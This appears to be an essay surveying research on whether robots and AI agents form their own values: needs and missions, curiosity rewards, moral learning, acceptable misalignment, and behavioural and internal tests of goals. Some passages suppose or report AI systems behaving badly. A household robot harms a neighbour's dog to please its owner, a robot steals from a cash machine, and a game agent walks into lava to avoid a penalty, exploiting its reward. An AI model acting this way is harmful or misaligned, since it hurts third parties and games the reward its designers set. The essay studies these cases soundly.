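Suppose someone wants a robot to sort fruit into different containers. In one kitchen, that could mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case. In another, it could mean putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The desire has to apply in both kitchens, so it can't be defined in terms of particular fruits or containers, and the robot has to work out the specific goal in each kitchen.

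A robot's desires are either needs or missions. Designers build in needs, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting enough pictures of fruit to train a classifier, before the robot starts work. The robot acquires missions, such as sorting fruit, later and usually from a user. Baldassarre and colleagues say that a need can generally be seen as a designer's purpose hardwired into the robot. They add that a robot can learn a mission only with guidance from something already hardwired, such as a need to find out what people want. On their account, the stacking arm's reward for learning was a designer's purpose from the start.

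A robot can also generate its own missions to support needs or missions it already has. The arm's stacking could be one of these, because it serves the need to learn. But the framework doesn't include desires that serve no other need or mission. If the arm stayed attached to stacking after it had stopped learning from it, an engineer using the framework would probably treat that as a fault.

### Matching, grounding and arbitrating

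A desire matches a purpose if the same states of the world satisfy both. For a mission M, the definition is

M = {m such that f(m) is in P}

Here m is a situation as the robot represents it, f translates that into the person's terms, and P is the set of situations the person wants. If the robot recognises fruit by colour, so that f translates "yellow" as "banana", it may fill the banana basket with lemons and register complete success.

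Designers can try to match a robot's needs to the user's purpose by hardwiring the needs, by having the user explain the purpose in words, or by letting the robot generalise from examples the user approves. Hardwired needs may not capture what people meant, words are ambiguous, and examples take up the user's time.

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) have the user state the robot's purpose in ordinary language. The robot has a built-in "alignment need", which drives it to ask questions until the user confirms that it has understood. One language model conducts this conversation, a second breaks the purpose into weighted missions, and a third writes a formula for each mission's urgency. The formula must give 0 only when the mission is complete and rise smoothly as the robot gets further from completing it. The researchers prepared 45 vague requests, such as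 "Place the apples where they belong", for three purposes: arranging apples, sorting cylinders and stacking cylinders. They report that the process produced valid missions and behaviours in simulation and on a physical robot. The user decides when the robot has understood, but the second model sets the weights, so the robot may have some priorities that no person chose.

Once a robot has a desire, it still has to ground that desire, which means finding goals that satisfy it in a particular place. The robot has to recognise the objects there, pick out the relevant ones and think of arrangements that would satisfy the desire. How many arrangements it should master depends on the purpose. Suppose there are four ways to sort some fruit, and the robot succeeds at them 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. If the user will accept any of them, only the highest success rate counts, and the robot scores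 1. If the user will ask for a particular one later, the average success rate counts, and the robot scores 0.5. The robot has much more reason to explore in the second case.

Desires can also conflict. One way to arbitrate is to give each desire a priority and choose by chance, with better odds for the more pressing ones:

chance of pursuing desire i = exp(β × pᵢ × uᵢ) / sum of the same term for every desire

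Here p is the priority of a desire, u is the current usefulness of acting on it, and β sets how strongly the robot favours the leading desire. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined robot that needs to recharge (priority 2) and has a mission to be near a smiling person during the day. The user first gives the mission priority 10, so the robot visits people all day and risks a flat battery. At night it passes a sleeping person on its way to the charger. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, and the robot then behaves well.

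To see how much that one number matters, suppose the battery is low, so that charging has a usefulness of 3 and visiting has a usefulness of 1, with β = 1:

| Priority of visiting | Visiting, p × u | Charging, p × u | Chance that the robot charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 73% |

The robot's need to recharge hasn't changed, though someone watching it before and after might conclude that it had come to care more about its battery.

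### Steering curiosity with a purpose

A purpose can direct a robot's learning without setting it a task. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested this on a simulated arm surrounded by three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes. The user gave the arm a purpose such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A vision system listed the objects in the scene, a language model picked out the relevant ones, and the arm started with its gripper near one of them.

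The arm's reward had three equally weighted parts. The first measured novelty by how much the predictions of several world models differed. The second was 1 if the gripper was within 15 centimetres of the relevant cube, and the third was 1 if that cube had risen by at least 5 centimetres. Suppose the relevant cube is blue and we average the three parts. Lifting the blue cube in a fairly familiar way (novelty 0.3) earns (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. Pushing the red cube far from the blue one (novelty 0.9) earns only 0.30. Once nothing is novel, lifting the blue cube still earns about 0.67, and pushing the red one earns nothing.

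Cartoni and colleagues then gave the arm 24 goals as pictures: 6 postures, 2 reaches, 8 pushes and 8 placements in a box. Compared with two kinds of curious arm that had no purpose, it did better on goals involving the cube named in its purpose and somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube. The most interesting result is that it learned to place the named cube in a box, even though its reward covered approaching and lifting but not boxes. The other arms had not begun to learn this. The size of these effects is uncertain because most conditions had only three training runs.

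This design, unlike a pure reward for learning, should produce a lasting preference because two of the three parts never fade. But anyone who had heard the instruction could have predicted a preference for the blue cube. If the arm came to prefer one way of playing with the cube, that preference would be a better candidate for a value of its own.

### Learning right and wrong from other people

A purpose narrows a robot's interests, but it doesn't cover everything the robot may do in pursuing them. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider how a robot might judge goals its designers never imagined, though they don't argue that anyone should build such robots.

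One proposal is that new goals could come from the robot's value function, which can also estimate the value of situations the robot has never been in. If the estimate for one of these situations is high enough, the robot adopts that situation as a goal. For example, a household robot that has learned what pleases its owner might predict that a cake would make the owner happy, and decide to bake one.

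The same extrapolation could go badly wrong. Suppose the robot estimates value as 0.8 × the owner's pleasure − 0.3 × the effort. A cake with a pleasure of 0.9 and an effort of 0.4 scores 0.60. Silencing the neighbours' barking dog, with a pleasure of 0.9 and an effort of 0.1, scores 0.69. The robot therefore chooses to silence the dog, perhaps injuring or killing it, because nothing in the estimate represents the dog's welfare or what the neighbours would think.

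Rolf and Crook would therefore add social motivators, such as empathy, obedience and a need for acceptance, to built-in ones such as pain and curiosity. The people around the robot would shape the social motivators through their reactions. Rolf and Crook prefer this to a list of rules, which can't cover every situation, gets harder to keep consistent as it grows, and may reflect the designers' ethics more than those of the people who live with the robot.

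Teaching a robot through approval has limits, though. A robot that has only fetched things around its owner's home may have no concept of possession. If its owner sends it to a cash machine and it can't make a withdrawal, it might see nothing wrong with stealing the money. People also learn bad conduct from those around them. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. They conclude that robots with human-like autonomy might have human-like moral failings.

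In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose giving a robot a simulated physiology, with essential variables and hormones, as a basis for judging what is good or bad for itself. The robot would then learn to judge what is good or bad for others by living among them. In their test scene, the robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot should respond with something like anger or compassion, work out who was responsible, and reproach the attacker or step in.

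They represent emotions with four numbers, which combine into an overall score for how good or bad a state is:

valence = hope − fear + relief − frustration

If the robot expects a blow to land and has a hope of 0.1 and a fear of 0.8, its valence is −0.7. If the blow misses, the fear turns into relief and the valence becomes 0.9. Shame works like fear but with expected blame, and pride works like hope but with expected praise.

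Getting a robot to care about harm to others is harder than getting it to care about harm to itself, because hitting another agent doesn't drain the robot's battery or damage its motors. The robot will mind only if the victim's cry acts on it as a punishment, and Balkenius and colleagues propose using other agents' emotional reactions in this way. Designers who followed this proposal would fix a sensitivity to distress, which may be the robot's most important moral value, and leave open what the robot comes to blame or excuse.

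In both proposals, robots of the same design could develop different values in different homes, as the minimum standard for a self-generated value requires. Those values would come largely from other people's reactions, but so do many of ours, and we don't usually say that a child's honesty belongs to her parents because they praised it. An owner who praised the robot only for baking, to make it love baking, would be much more like Beth's dean.

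### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Whatever designers fix, a robot that keeps learning may do things that people don't want. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible both in theory and in practice. Building robots that could make moral choices for themselves wouldn't guarantee it, because such robots might not share our values. Giving a robot a set of human values runs into four problems:

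- Someone has to choose the values, and may not represent everyone.
- A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change.
- Designers may be unable to convey all the exceptions and background assumptions to a machine.

This shows that no robot can satisfy everybody, which is also true of people, but it doesn't rule out a robot that follows a narrow rule, such as stopping its arm when someone's hand is in the way. Van Lier and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that getting as close as possible to human values is the wrong target. A robot could match human values almost perfectly and still learn one thing that nobody could accept.

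They ask instead when the risk left over after all safety measures is acceptable. They compare it to the risk in a playground, where children will sometimes fall however good the design. The remaining risk must meet three conditions. First, it must be limited, which depends on how severe and reversible the harm is as well as how likely. A frequent failure that is easy to repair may be tolerable when a rare catastrophe isn't. Second, it must be justified, including to the people who bear it. Third, the assessment must stay open to revision as conditions change. Rising temperatures, for example, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers to judge the remaining risk of a high-risk system acceptable, but it doesn't fully specify how to make that judgment.

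To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test the robot and make clear what it can and can't do. Experts would then decide where it is suitable. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital would let the robot learn under supervision and phase out behaviour that proved useless or harmful. The remaining behaviours would form an "authorized envelope", which would limit what the robot could learn in a private home. The researchers compare this with keeping animals. We live safely with dogs, even though they don't fully share our values, because we know roughly what they can do.

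### What each choice leaves for the robot

Van Lier and colleagues also distinguish between constraints that fix the content of a robot's behaviour and constraints that fix only its form. "Stack the cups" fixes content. "Practise whatever you are improving at" fixes only form, because it leaves open what the robot will practise. The more content designers fix, the less there is that could be the robot's own, however strongly and consistently it later prefers something:

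| What people fix | What the arm can still settle | What a lasting preference for stacking could show |
|---|---|---|
| A need to stack cups | How to stack them | Only that the design works |
| A mission to learn about cups | What to do with them | Perhaps a value of stacking, but not of cups |
| A reward for learning and a ban on touching people | Almost any activity with objects | Perhaps a value of its own |
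| A reward for people's approval | Whatever earns approval | Nothing about ownership until someone checks what people praised |

Banning an activity removes less evidence about whether a robot has formed its own values than prescribing one does. If the arm could come to favour any of eight activities, banning one leaves seven to choose from, while prescribing one leaves no choice. A designer can therefore use bans to make a robot considerably safer and still learn something from what it comes to favour. Enough bans, however, amount to an instruction. If the arm may touch only the cups, favouring them is not evidence that it has values of its own.

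Supervised trials complicate the evidence in a similar way. If a museum's staff phase out every habit that annoys them, people have selected the robot's remaining habits, much as breeders selected retrievers that like fetching. The staff's influence is weaker than a breeder's, though, because they may have only tolerated a habit such as stacking cups.

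## Showing that the robot has a value at all

The museum's robot arm might return to its cups every morning because it is still learning, repeating a habit, or reaching for whatever is closest to its gripper, even if staff say it loves stacking. Designers need to rule out these explanations before they conclude that the arm values stacking and ask whose value it is.

### What people see in a rolling ball

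Two experiments at the University of Hertfordshire suggest that people's impressions of a robot reveal little about what it is pursuing. Both used a toy robot from *Star Wars*, a ball about 7 centimetres across with a magnetic head, which rolled around a table. Its intrinsic reward was predictive information, which measures how much its past sensor readings help predict its future ones. This is high when the readings are varied but still predictable. One version kept adapting its network to increase predictive information. The researchers let the other version's network adapt beforehand and then froze it, so that robot reacted to its sensors but learned nothing new.

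In a pilot study reported in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019), 16 participants had to work out how each version of the robot explored the table and stop it from rolling off the one open side. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on any of eight qualities. The frozen robot mostly drove in circles, but only two participants mentioned this. The researchers had hoped that people would think the adaptive robot was coming towards them. According to *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2022), participants instead judged it to be "rather suicidal", even though it couldn't sense the edge of the table and so could hardly have wanted to go over it.

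For the main study, Scheunemann and colleagues put a wall around the table and gave 24 people a wand for nudging the robot. The participants spent about five minutes with each version and had to decide whether the two behaved differently. They then rated the adaptive robot higher on some qualities but not others:

| Rating | Scale | Adaptive robot's lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1–7 | 0.83 | 0.007 |
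| Competence | 1–7 | 0 | 0.988 |
| Likeness to a human | 1–5 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| Likeness to a living thing | 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Likeability | 1–5 | 0.40 | 0.038 |
| Intelligence | 1–5 | 0.10 | 0.715 |

Here p is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if people really saw the two versions alike. The researchers had predicted the warmth result, which makes it more convincing than the likeability result.

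It is less clear what people were responding to. The adaptive robot controlled its motors directly, so it could wobble and reverse, while the frozen one used a balancing program and only rolled forwards. Scheunemann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the adaptive robot seemed more alive because of its movements, its reactions or its motivation. They still think its motivation mainly explains why it seemed warmer, because the adaptive robot in the pilot also seemed warmer, though slightly less alive. But the pilot's difference in warmth could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

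Neither study tested whether the robot preferred anything on the table. People found the robot whose behaviour kept changing warmer, which doesn't suggest a lasting preference. Ratings like these can't show that the arm values stacking, though they may help designers build more appealing robots. The arm also can't tell anyone what it values, and the answers of robots that can talk raise other problems.

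### Choices in new settings and at a cost

A better test is to give the arm choices it hasn't faced before. An engineer could put the cups, the ball and the bell equally far from the gripper, leave the arm alone and record what it picks over many trials. The engineer could then swap the objects around, change the lighting, and replace the cups with wooden blocks. If the arm always reaches to the left whatever is there, it prefers a location rather than an object. If it stacks blocks as readily as cups, it probably likes building towers, whatever they are made of. If it ignores the blocks, the engineer should check that it can grip them before concluding that it doesn't want to.

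Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through a grid, one square at a time, to a goal square. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

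The researchers also put a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

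The model collected useless keys although nobody had asked it to. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The attraction seems stronger where the key lay on one of the best routes, but the model also made many more mistakes in those grids, which confounds the comparison. The attraction seems too weak to count as a value.

An engineer can measure how strong a preference is by attaching an unwanted consequence to acting on it. In the experiments that undermined drive theory, the rats that crossed an electrified grid to explore were better evidence of curiosity than rats that could explore without crossing one. For a robot, the consequence must be something it already has reason to avoid. Higher electricity use, for example, would not deter an arm that has no reward for saving electricity.

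Time works better as the thing the arm gives up, because discounting makes a delayed activity worth less. At the toy table, stacking is worth 1.62 to the arm and ringing the bell is worth 1. If the engineer covers the cups so that the arm must wait n steps before it can stack, stacking is worth 1.62 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 1.06 after four steps and 0.96 after five. An arm that accounts for the delay will therefore wait four steps for the cups but not five.

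If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the arm would wait 66 steps for the same reward. So if one robot gives up more than another, the only difference may be that it discounts future rewards less. It is more useful to compare how much the same robot will give up for different things.

### Changing what the result is worth

Choice tests can't separate a goal from a habit, because an arm with a strong enough habit will reach for the cups in every trial. Psychologists separate the two with outcome devaluation, the method Adams used on his overtrained rats. In an earlier study, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the other food. When pressing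 no longer delivered anything, the first group pressed less than the control group.

The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so the difference between the groups must depend on which food the rats had come to dislike. The rats received no food during the test. If pressing had delivered the food they disliked, they could have learned during the test to stop, whether or not they had been pressing to get it.

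An engineer can copy a trained robot arm exactly and switch off its learning during a test. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents that uses this, though they haven't run it. One copy of the agent would train briefly and another at length. The experimenter would then make the result worthless, either by setting its reward to 0 in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

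In the toy table example, suppose the engineer repeatedly starts the arm with a cup poised over another and gives it a reward of −1 for letting go, until its estimate for the poised cup has fallen from 2 to −1. The arm never repeats the earlier steps, so its estimates stay at 1.8 with a cup in the gripper and 1.62 at the start. If it relies on these stored estimates, it will still choose the cups over the bell, and will have no reason to stop until it has carried one cup over another. If it plans ahead with a world model instead, it will calculate that stacking is now worth 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81 and ring the bell straight away.

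Rats can show a similar pattern. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform a sequence of two actions, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Later, rats that had become ill immediately after drinking it performed the second action less than rats that had become ill hours afterwards, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness made rats perform the first action less too. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to two different motivational processes rather than stored estimates. Still, an engineer would benefit from recording a robot's first reach for a cup separately from its final release.

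A robot arm that keeps stacking after devaluation may have a habit, or it may not have learned what its actions lead to. Schulz and Scheuber's design is meant to distinguish the two. An agent with an overly strong habit should ignore the change only after long training, should still have learned which action produces which result, and should respond normally if the experimenter disables the part of the network that links cues directly to actions. An agent with poor knowledge of results should ignore the change even after brief training, and disabling that part shouldn't help. This last check is impossible if the agent has no such separable part. Long training also may not create a habit. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them and failed each time.

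If the arm stops stacking, it wasn't acting purely from habit, but it may not have been planning either. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that early devaluation results also fit a simpler mechanism called the successor representation. An arm using it stores how often it expects to reach each later state, after discounting, and multiplies this by the state's current reward. It would store 0.81 for the finished tower, so when the tower's reward drops from 2 to −1, its estimate changes from 1.62 to −0.81 without any planning. This distinction matters little for whether the arm has a value, because in both cases its behaviour depends on what the tower is worth.

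Devaluing towers doesn't show whether the arm wants them only as a source of learning. To find out, the engineer can leave the arm's learning on and make two other changes. One is to stop rewarding anything the arm does with cups. The other is to swap in cups that stack only upside down, so that the usual movement no longer builds a tower:

| Why the arm returns to the cups | If cups stop producing reward | If the usual movement stops working |
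|---|---|---|
| It is still learning from them | It moves on | It practises a new movement as long as it is improving |
| Its estimates are out of date | It continues for a while, then moves on | It repeats the old movement for a while |
| It has a habit | It keeps stacking | It keeps repeating the old movement |
| It has a lasting preference for towers | It keeps stacking | It looks for another way to build a tower |

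An ordinary reinforcement learner can keep up the behavior in the last row forever only if it has a stored goal that it keeps choosing or a reward that never runs out.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general way of discovering what a robot wants. The engineer records the robot's behaviour and calculates which reward would make that behaviour the best choice. The difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, these two rewards make an arm with γ = 0.9 behave identically at the toy table:

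| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 0 | 0.9 |
| Carry it over another cup | 0 | 0.8 |
| Let go, which completes the stack | 2 | 0 |
| Ring the bell | 1 | 1 |
| Return from stacking | 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62 |

Anyone would conclude from the first reward that the arm wants towers, and from the second that it likes handling cups and doesn't care about towers.

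The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping. This method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward to every step from s to the next state s′:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential is 0 at the start, 1 with a cup in the gripper, 2 with a cup poised and 0 once the trial has ended. Carrying a cup therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The arm can't gain reward by repeatedly picking up a cup, because putting it back earns −1. Over a whole trial, the extra rewards cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

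The engineer could not tell which reward the arm has by watching it at this table, but could find out with an experiment. If the engineer ended every trial as soon as a cup was poised, an arm with the first reward would get nothing from the cups and learn to ring the bell, while an arm with the second would still get 1.62 from them. Changing γ to 0.5 would also distinguish the two rewards, since stacking would then be worth 0.5 under the first and 1.3 under the second.

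Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal exactly. This requires an observer who sees everything and can freely design the agent's surroundings, and an agent that always chooses the best action and generalises perfectly. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions, and a learning robot wouldn't either. If the arm wrongly believes that the bell is stuck to the table, it will never ring the bell, and an observer who doesn't know about this belief will conclude that the arm dislikes bells.

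Ng and Russell pointed out an even more basic problem in 2000, which is that a reward of 0 everywhere explains anything a robot does, because it makes every behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. This is sensible, but the observer is adding an assumption that the behaviour itself doesn't support.

It gets worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the robot is. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. The arm's stacking then has at least three explanations:

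- The arm wants towers and is good at getting what it wants.
- It hates towers and reliably does the opposite of what it wants.
- It wants nothing and has a reflex that makes it stack.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent values, because different combinations of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, can produce the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd ones are about as simple as any that fit. With people, we get around this by making assumptions about how they choose and what counts as a mistake. With a robot, engineers are in a better position because they can read the planner's code.

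Skalse and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much different kinds of behaviour can reveal about a robot's reward. A robot that always chooses the best action reveals only which action is best in each state, while one that makes mistakes can reveal more. If the observer knows the rule that makes it choose better actions more often, then picking the cups in 99% of trials indicates a stronger preference than picking them in 60%. Even then, potential shaping leaves some uncertainty about the reward. The observer also needs to know the robot's discount factor, γ, because an arm that rings the bell at the toy table might find bells more rewarding than stacks, or it might discount later rewards heavily, with a γ of 0.5.

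Despite these limits, the engineer can establish that the arm prefers stacking without knowing which step of it produces the reward, because both rewards in the table make stacking worth 1.62 and the bell worth 1. The method is more likely to mislead if the engineer looks for a reward that depends only on where the objects are. The arm is actually rewarded for learning, so an engineer who inferred a reward for towers would wrongly predict that it will stack forever.

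### Measuring how strongly a robot pursues a goal

Before asking which goal a robot has, an engineer can ask whether its behaviour looks goal-directed at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation that compares how well two hypotheses fit a system's behaviour: that it is an agent pursuing some goal with occasional random actions, or that it is a device following a fixed rule.

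Suppose the arm chooses between the cups and the bell ten times and picks the cups nine times. The cups were closer in five trials, and the arm picked them in all five. It also picked them in four of the five trials where the bell was closer. One hypothesis is that the arm seeks towers but makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, which gives the observed choices a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1. Another is that it takes whichever object is closer, also with 10% errors. It took the closer object only six times, so under this hypothesis the probability is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴. The observed choices are therefore 729 times as probable under the first hypothesis. If the cups had been closer in every trial, both hypotheses would have predicted the same choices, and the engineer could not have used the trials to tell them apart.

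MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a suspected goal, they consider agents that pursue it with every possible degree of skill and otherwise act as randomly as they can. They then find the one that best predicts the behaviour:

MEG = average log probability of the robot's choices under that model − average log probability under random guessing

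If the arm picks the cups over the bell in 80% of trials, the best model gives the cups a probability of 0.8. The first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, the second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the MEG is 0.19. An arm that always picked the cups would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. An arm that picked the cups 20% of the time would also score 0.19, because consistent avoidance raises the score as much as consistent pursuit.

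The score is higher when success would be harder to achieve by accident. Suppose the arm has eight possible activities and always stacks. It scores ln 8, or about 2.08, for the goal of stacking, but only 0.69 for the goal of doing anything with cups, which four of the eight activities satisfy. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a target area without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the agent's score for reaching it fell, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent still headed for the nearest target squares.

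The measure depends heavily on what the engineer decides to track. If the candidate goals include particular movements, any robot that does the same thing every time gets the highest possible score, so a pure habit would look perfectly goal-directed. The engineer should therefore measure results, such as towers. But a robot that wants towers only because of what they lead to can look just as directed at towers as one that wants them for their own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the robot can affect the later result only through the earlier one.

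A low score can also mean that the robot lacks skill. An arm that tries to build six-cup towers but usually drops the third cup may look aimless. Everitt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a measure that accounts for an agent's abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, language models' goal-directedness on this measure differs from their performance and is fairly consistent across tasks.

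Other researchers use graded scales. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect many of these in a compendium of ways to evaluate AI agents. The most relevant come from Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It rates a system from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

| Quality | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
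|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps a goal within one setting | Keeps robust policies that carry over to other settings |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Identifies the direct results of its actions | Reliably compares several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Starts simple plans | Sustains self-directed activity across settings |
| Temporal commitment | Drops tasks at once | Reliably keeps up tasks of medium length | Persists despite deliberate disruption |
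| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Is mostly coherent | Reasons consistently across settings |

The purpose scale helps here because it distinguishes a preference that holds in one setting from one that carries over to others. If the arm stacks cups only on its own table, it is at level 2, and if it also stacks blocks in another room, it is closer to level 4. High scores on the other scales are less informative, because a robot can have a simple, lasting preference, such as always using the same charger, without much foresight.

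The compendium also includes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of goal complexity. At the top level, an agent generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives. This is closer to what people mean by a robot with a mind of its own, but the scale doesn't measure whether any of those goals last.

### Looking inside the network

Many of the problems with behavioural tests arise because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Engineers can look for the mechanism in the robot's network. The easiest place to start is the value function, since the robot already computes it. Engineers can show the network versions of the same scene, for example with the cups scattered, then two stacked, then three, and see whether its value estimate rises each time.

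*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a test of this kind on an agent in a survival game that rewarded achievements such as finding a diamond. The test counts how often the agent's estimates for altered states follow the order an expert would expect. It also helps to explain why the agent ended 69% of the recorded games by walking into lava.

This agent seems to have walked into lava to avoid a penalty rather than from any attachment to lava, though an observer might have called it suicidal too. According to its value function, it expected very little further reward once it had collected almost everything. Dying from poor health brought a penalty, but dying in lava did not. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for any death, the agent stopped walking into lava and got much better at the two hardest tasks. But to show that the arm has a lasting preference,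 the engineer would have to find high value estimates for towers over several weeks and in different settings.

In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked for goals inside a network that guided a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network had apparently learned more than one goal. They found eleven channels, or groups of numbers inside the network, that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. This is strong evidence that the network had a goal, because changing the suspected goal directly also changed the behaviour, though not every time.

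Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with the language model in their grid. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It blurred the positions of the goal and the model, but its best estimates were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting five moves in a row succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

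They also used the reconstructed grids to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty map. This would be an important advantage over behavioural tests, which can't easily distinguish a confused robot from an indifferent one. But a grid often allows more than one good move, so some of these matches may be coincidence. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did.

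A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once and at particular positions in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions their probes had read, had no effect. They therefore call the link between these representations and the model's behaviour an open question.

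The most convincing internal test for the stacking arm would be to find the activity that represents a tower and edit it to represent a tower elsewhere on the table. If the arm then built its tower there, using movements it had never practised, the engineer would have good evidence that it was trying to build towers. An arm whose designers had programmed it to build towers could pass the same test.

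## Tracing a value to its source

Suppose the engineer is satisfied that the arm values building towers. That value could have come from the design, the surroundings, luck or the arm's own choices. Luck includes the network's random starting connection strengths, and perhaps a cup that rolled back within reach on the second day.

These sources are hard to separate because each works through the others. Most of the arm's early choices were random exploration, so they were also luck, and they would not have produced the value without cups. To separate the sources, the engineer needs many copies of the robot, has to change one thing at a time, and should start before switching any of them on, because watching one robot for longer won't help.

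### Writing the prediction down first

Nobody can infer a self-generated value from the robot's design. The designers know that design best, so the test is whether they can predict the value. Before training begins, they list the lasting preferences they think the robot could form and give each a probability.

Researchers in artificial life have used surprise to test for a related property, emergence. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) applies such a test to robots. The designer describes the robot's parts, such as sensors and wheels, in one vocabulary, and an observer who fully understands the design describes the robot's behaviour, such as following walls, in another. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two descriptions isn't obvious to the observer and so surprises them. Ronald and Sipper admit that people are easy to surprise, so they care more about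 how quickly the surprise wears off.

Surprise after the event is weak evidence, because a careless designer will feel more of it than a careful one. A written forecast at least gives a number to argue about. If the designers gave the outcome a probability of p, then

surprise = −log₂ p

If the robots build towers, the surprise is 1 bit for designers who gave this a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits for designers who gave it 1/64. A second team with the full design and a simulator should make its own forecast. If that team predicts the towers, the first team was bad at forecasting. A team might also correctly predict that half the arms will start stacking, but not which half. We would expect this if the preference depends on each arm's history, though a coin toss for each arm would produce the same pattern.

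### Copies of one robot

The engineer then runs many copies in the same world. If they all end up stacking, the preference comes from the design or the table, even if nobody predicted it. If they develop different preferences, neither the design nor the table fully explains any one of them. Running more copies in other worlds, say with blocks instead of cups, shows how much the surroundings matter.

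Copies of the same agent diverge easily. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes five simulated agents that started with every preference at zero. The preferences were for dispositions rather than objects. One agent settled on "impulsive" by step 7 and another on "calm" by about step 75, while a third stayed "alert" throughout. The other two became "pessimistic", one of them only at step 508 after changing its dominant disposition twice. The program includes a feedback loop that strengthens a preference as it forms, so its designers built in the tendency to settle on a disposition. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left thirteen copies of an AI agent on identical simulated islands, and these copies also diverged.

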